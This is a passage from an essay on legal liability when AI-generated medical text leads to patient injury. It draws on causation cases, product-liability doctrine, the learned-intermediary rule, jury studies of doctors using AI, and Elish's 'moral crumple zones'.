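Courts have held people liable for written words that led someone else to cause an injury. In the 1989 English case *Prendergast v Sam & Dee*, a doctor prescribed the antibiotic Amoxil in such poor handwriting that the pharmacist read it as Daonil, a diabetes drug. The patient, who wasn't diabetic, suffered permanent brain damage. The doctor argued that the pharmacist had broken the chain of causation, because other details on the prescription should have alerted him. The Court of Appeal disagreed because such a misreading was foreseeable. The doctor bore 25% of the liability and the pharmacist 75%.

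The second step assumes that a free act is enough to break the chain of causation. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later act typically breaks the chain when it is free, deliberate and informed. A doctor who prescribes amoxicillin because a summary wrongly lists no allergies acts freely, but she is misinformed about the patient's allergy. If the patient had told her about it and she had prescribed the drug anyway, the company would have a much stronger argument that her decision broke the chain.

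The main reply to the third step is that another person's foreseeable decision usually does not end the first party's liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, applies this even when the other person is negligent, if the likelihood of that negligence was one of the risks that made the original conduct careless. Developers would struggle to argue that over-reliance is unforeseeable, because the FDA and the AI Act both name it and experiments have repeatedly produced it. Very careless reliance might still end the developer's liability, for example if a doctor ignored a specific warning beside the answer.

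The fourth step assumes that only one party can be responsible, but courts often divide liability, as they did between the doctor and the pharmacist. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same even if a third party, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. The injured person's own fault can reduce that liability, which gives companies a stronger defence against patients who acted on a chatbot's advice themselves.

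None of these replies proves the company is liable. The patient must still show that the injury would not have happened without the text, which is the fifth test for the reported cases. In a negligence claim, the patient must also show the company was careless, and a single wrong answer from a system that is usually right may not be enough.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when gathering wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants after eating them. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column in the paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice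 had a painful skin reaction.

A chatbot's answer is text, like the newspaper column, but software produces it on request for one person. The American court suggested that, unlike a book, software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a wrong dose, which is both the content of the answer and a malfunction of the software. The suits against OpenAI may force courts to decide whether to treat such an error as content or as a malfunction.

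### The learned intermediary

American drug companies have a more established defence, the learned-intermediary doctrine. Under it, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Courts have applied the doctrine to many medical devices too. Even if the company's warning was inadequate, a patient who sues usually has to show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

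A drug label lists particular risks, such as kidney damage, so a doctor can avoid prescribing the drug to a patient with weak kidneys. A company that sells diagnostic software could argue that it warned doctors about errors and told them to use their own judgement, but doctors can't tell from that general warning which answers are wrong. The learned intermediary doctrine also relies on the doctor's own view of the patient, which the software's text may have shaped.

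The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't normally protect a company whose product has a defective design. It also gives little protection to a company whose chatbot answers patients directly, because there is no doctor between the company and the patient, even if the chatbot tells the patient to consult one.

Exemption from device regulation can also leave a developer more exposed to lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law bars many state injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Exempt software has had no such review, so its developer cannot use that defence.

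### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A doctor is negligent if her care falls below what competent colleagues would have provided. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this standard to doctors who receive advice from an AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows the four situations in which the patient is injured.

| The AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | Liability under the usual standard |
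|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Wrong for this patient | Follows it | Probably not liable |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows it | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects it | Probably not liable |

A doctor's liability depends on whether she gave standard care, whatever the AI recommended. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange and dangerous suggestions, but it also discourages doctors from accepting unusual advice that is right, so some injuries that AI could prevent will still occur. If using AI becomes routine, the standard may change, and a doctor who doesn't consult AI could appear careless.

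Juries may not follow the table exactly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought the doctor no similar benefit. Participants seemed to give doctors some credit for following the AI, as well as for giving standard care.

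People judge a mistake more harshly when the person who made it disagreed with an AI that was right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed version, nearly three quarters of participants sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with a little over half if the radiologist had used no AI and about half if the AI had missed it too. Participants who were told how often the AI raised false alarms were less inclined to blame the radiologist for ignoring it.

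Participants in both studies read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. But if doctors expect juries to react as the participants did, they have a reason to accept advice they doubt, which makes their review less independent than the fourth criterion assumes. Software that logs its warnings would increase this pressure, because a patient's lawyer could use records like those from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where reviewers often considered the clinician's response to a red alert unjustified.

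### Who should take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) criticizes these arrangements in general. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them. A doctor who signs a summary she had no time to check is in a similar position.

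Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. It also found that requiring oversight makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm, because a person appears to be in control. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case. Green wrote about governments, but a regulator could ask the same of a company that relies on clinicians to catch its errors.

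Keeping a named person responsible has advantages. The doctor is often the only one who can examine the patient and stop a particular decision, and possible liability gives her a reason to do so. The patient also needs someone who can explain what happened. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor shared responsibility without a clear division, each might leave the checking to the others.

But liability can only make people more careful about errors they can catch. In the biopsy case, the doctor ticked "no" for blood thinners on a form without asking the patient, and a court could fairly blame her for that. She could not have known that the summary had dropped a drug mentioned in one letter among 180 pages. The developer could have tested how often its summaries omit blood thinners, and the hospital could have given the doctor time to go through the patient's tablets with the patient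 before the biopsy. A rule that made only the doctor pay would give the developer and the hospital little reason to take these steps.
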